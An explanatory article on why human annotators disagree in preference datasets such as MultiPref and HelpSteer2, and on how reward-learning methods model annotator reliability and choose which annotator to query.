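### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared the same responses. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Because these figures leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, many of the disagreements aren't just near ties.

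The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

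The trade-off between detail and brevity is therefore the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not mistakes. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the same annotators again. Two responses may differ mainly in length, but someone who chose the longer one might choose the shorter one the next day. The samples were also small, with 100 pairs per dataset used to develop the categories and 50 more to check that the researchers agreed on them.

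Standard reward models mostly miss these disagreements. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings, its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points where annotators agreed and by 1.22 where they didn't. The difference was 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

Majority votes hide some of the disagreement among annotators before training starts. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the majority of a random group of five will prefer A 68% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority votes would infer a score gap of 0.77 between A and B, almost twice the 0.41 it would infer from the individual answers.

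### A reliability score for each annotator

Another approach assumes that annotators share the same values but differ in how consistently they act on them. In the model that the survey by Liu and colleagues describes as a common choice, annotator j has a *reliability parameter* β_j, and

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_j × (value of A − value of B))).

An annotator with a β of zero answers at random. When the gap in value between two options is 1, an annotator with a β of 1 makes errors 27% of the time, and one with a β of 4 makes them 2% of the time. Only the product of β and the gap affects the answers, so the learner has to fix one annotator's β or the scale of the values.

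This model can lead the learner to treat a minority as careless annotators. In the 60/40 example, if the learner estimates that A is better, no positive β fits the 40% of annotators who always choose B. The best fit the model allows is a β of zero, so the learner ignores these annotators and becomes very confident in the majority's view. Allowing negative β would fit their answers to this pair, but it would imply that they dislike whatever the majority likes on every subject.

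An annotator's reliability may also depend on the topic. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each annotator a separate β for each category of prompt, so that someone can be reliable on economics but not on music. Other models in the survey let β depend on an annotator's background, or let values differ between annotators. The personalised models need far more data about each person, unless many people's preferences vary along the same few dimensions.

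### When a less consistent annotator teaches more

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. To see why, we can write the information gain from an annotator with reliability β as

H(answer) − average of h(1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))),

where the average is over the gaps that the learner considers possible. Raising β always lowers the second term, unless the alternatives are exactly tied. A less reliable annotator can therefore be more informative only by being harder to predict, which increases the first term.

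If the learner's prior makes a gap of any size equally likely to favour A or B, the first term is 1 bit for every annotator, so the most reliable annotator's answer is the most informative. But if A is already known to be better and only the size of the gap is uncertain, a perfectly reliable annotator always chooses A, which provides no information. For example, if the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3, an answer from an annotator with a β of 1 provides 0.072 bits, while one from a more reliable annotator with a β of 4 provides only 0.009 bits.

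Once the learner knows the gap fairly accurately, the Fisher information about it is

β² p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that this annotator chooses the better summary. For a given gap, this is highest when β × gap is about 2.4, as in the earlier calculation for measuring strength. An annotator with a β of 4 is more informative than one with a β of 1 if the gap is below about 1.1, and less informative if it is larger. At a gap of 0.2, the more reliable annotator provides 14 times as much information, but at a gap of 2 the less reliable one provides 20 times as much.

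This agrees with Barnett and colleagues' numerical results for normally distributed beliefs. High reliability was best when the learner's belief was very wide or centred on a tie, and lower reliability was best when the belief was narrow and clearly favoured one side.

#### Why constant error is different

Under constant error, a less reliable annotator can never be more informative, provided that both error rates are known and below 50%. Suppose one annotator errs 5% of the time and another 15%. The learner can imitate the second by taking the first annotator's answers and reversing a random 11% of them. In general, to turn an error rate of ε₁ into a higher rate ε₂, it reverses a share

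(ε₂ − ε₁) / (1 − 2ε₁)

of the answers. Random reversals can't add information about the preferences, so the annotator with the 5% error rate is at least as informative on every question.

The same trick doesn't work under Bradley–Terry noise, because the learner would need to know the gap it is trying to estimate. To make an annotator with a β of 4 look like one with a β of 1, it would have to reverse 37% of the answers at a gap of 0.2 but only 12% at a gap of 2.

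#### Changing the pair instead of the annotator

A learner that can create its own alternatives doesn't need less reliable annotators, even under Bradley–Terry noise. In the linear model, reducing the differences between two summaries to a quarter has the same effect on the answers as reducing β from 4 to 1, so the learner can get the information a less reliable annotator would give by showing the more reliable one a closer pair. A less reliable annotator is useful only when the available pairs are too far apart and the annotator's mistakes depend on how far apart the alternatives are.

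### Choosing whom to ask

Barnett and colleagues choose the annotator whose answer is expected to leave the most accurate posterior, measured by squared error or by the log probability it assigns to the true weights. The second measure is equivalent to maximising information gain. They tested both in simulations where 21 people with known reliabilities compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. Both rules did better than always asking the most reliable person or choosing someone at random. The rules favoured reliable people at first and less reliable ones later, as the learner moved from finding out which restaurant was better to finding out by how much. The pairs were random, so the learner couldn't ask a reliable person about a closer pair instead.

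The best choice of annotator also depends on cost. Under constant error, a balanced question provides about six times as much information at a 5% error rate as at 30%, so the more accurate annotator is worth up to six times the price. Freedman and colleagues account for these costs and let the learner decide when to stop asking questions and use what it has learned. Their algorithm plans several steps ahead, because a question may be worth its cost only if it changes later decisions.

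In Freedman and colleagues' main example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are more relevant. Knowing the order of relevance isn't enough to choose a conference, because one is best if applied papers have a relevance of 8 and another is best if they have a relevance of 6. In either case, the most reliable professor, with a β of 50, would always prefer applied papers to benchmark papers, which have a relevance of 5, so that answer wouldn't distinguish the two cases. The researchers note that a noisier professor can sometimes be more informative here.

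The noisier professor in the example, however, has a β of only 0.01. This professor would choose applied papers 50.75% of the time if their relevance was 8 and 50.25% if it was 6. It would take about 40,000 answers for that difference to reach two standard errors, and each simulation lasted only 1,000 steps. Choosing the professor worked much better than getting one at random, but probably because the learner could avoid the two who were almost guessing.

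Liu, Shi and Sun choose the question and the annotator together. Their method extends D-optimal selection by multiplying each comparison's Fisher information by β² and adjusting p for the annotator's reliability. When two options are nearly tied, an annotator with a β of 2 for law and 0.5 for music is 16 times as informative about law as about music. They prove that, with enough data, their method reaches the smallest possible determinant of the estimation error, and that choosing only the questions or only the annotators does worse. The main proof assumes that the learner knows every β and that the annotators have the same values.

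They also tested the method on PRISM, estimating each annotator's reliability from the data. But PRISM's 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, and its creators collected the data to study how preferences differ between people. A low β may therefore mean someone has unusual tastes. Before a learner stops asking such a person, it should repeat a few questions they have already answered. If they give the same answers again, disagreement with the majority is a poor reason to call them unreliable.
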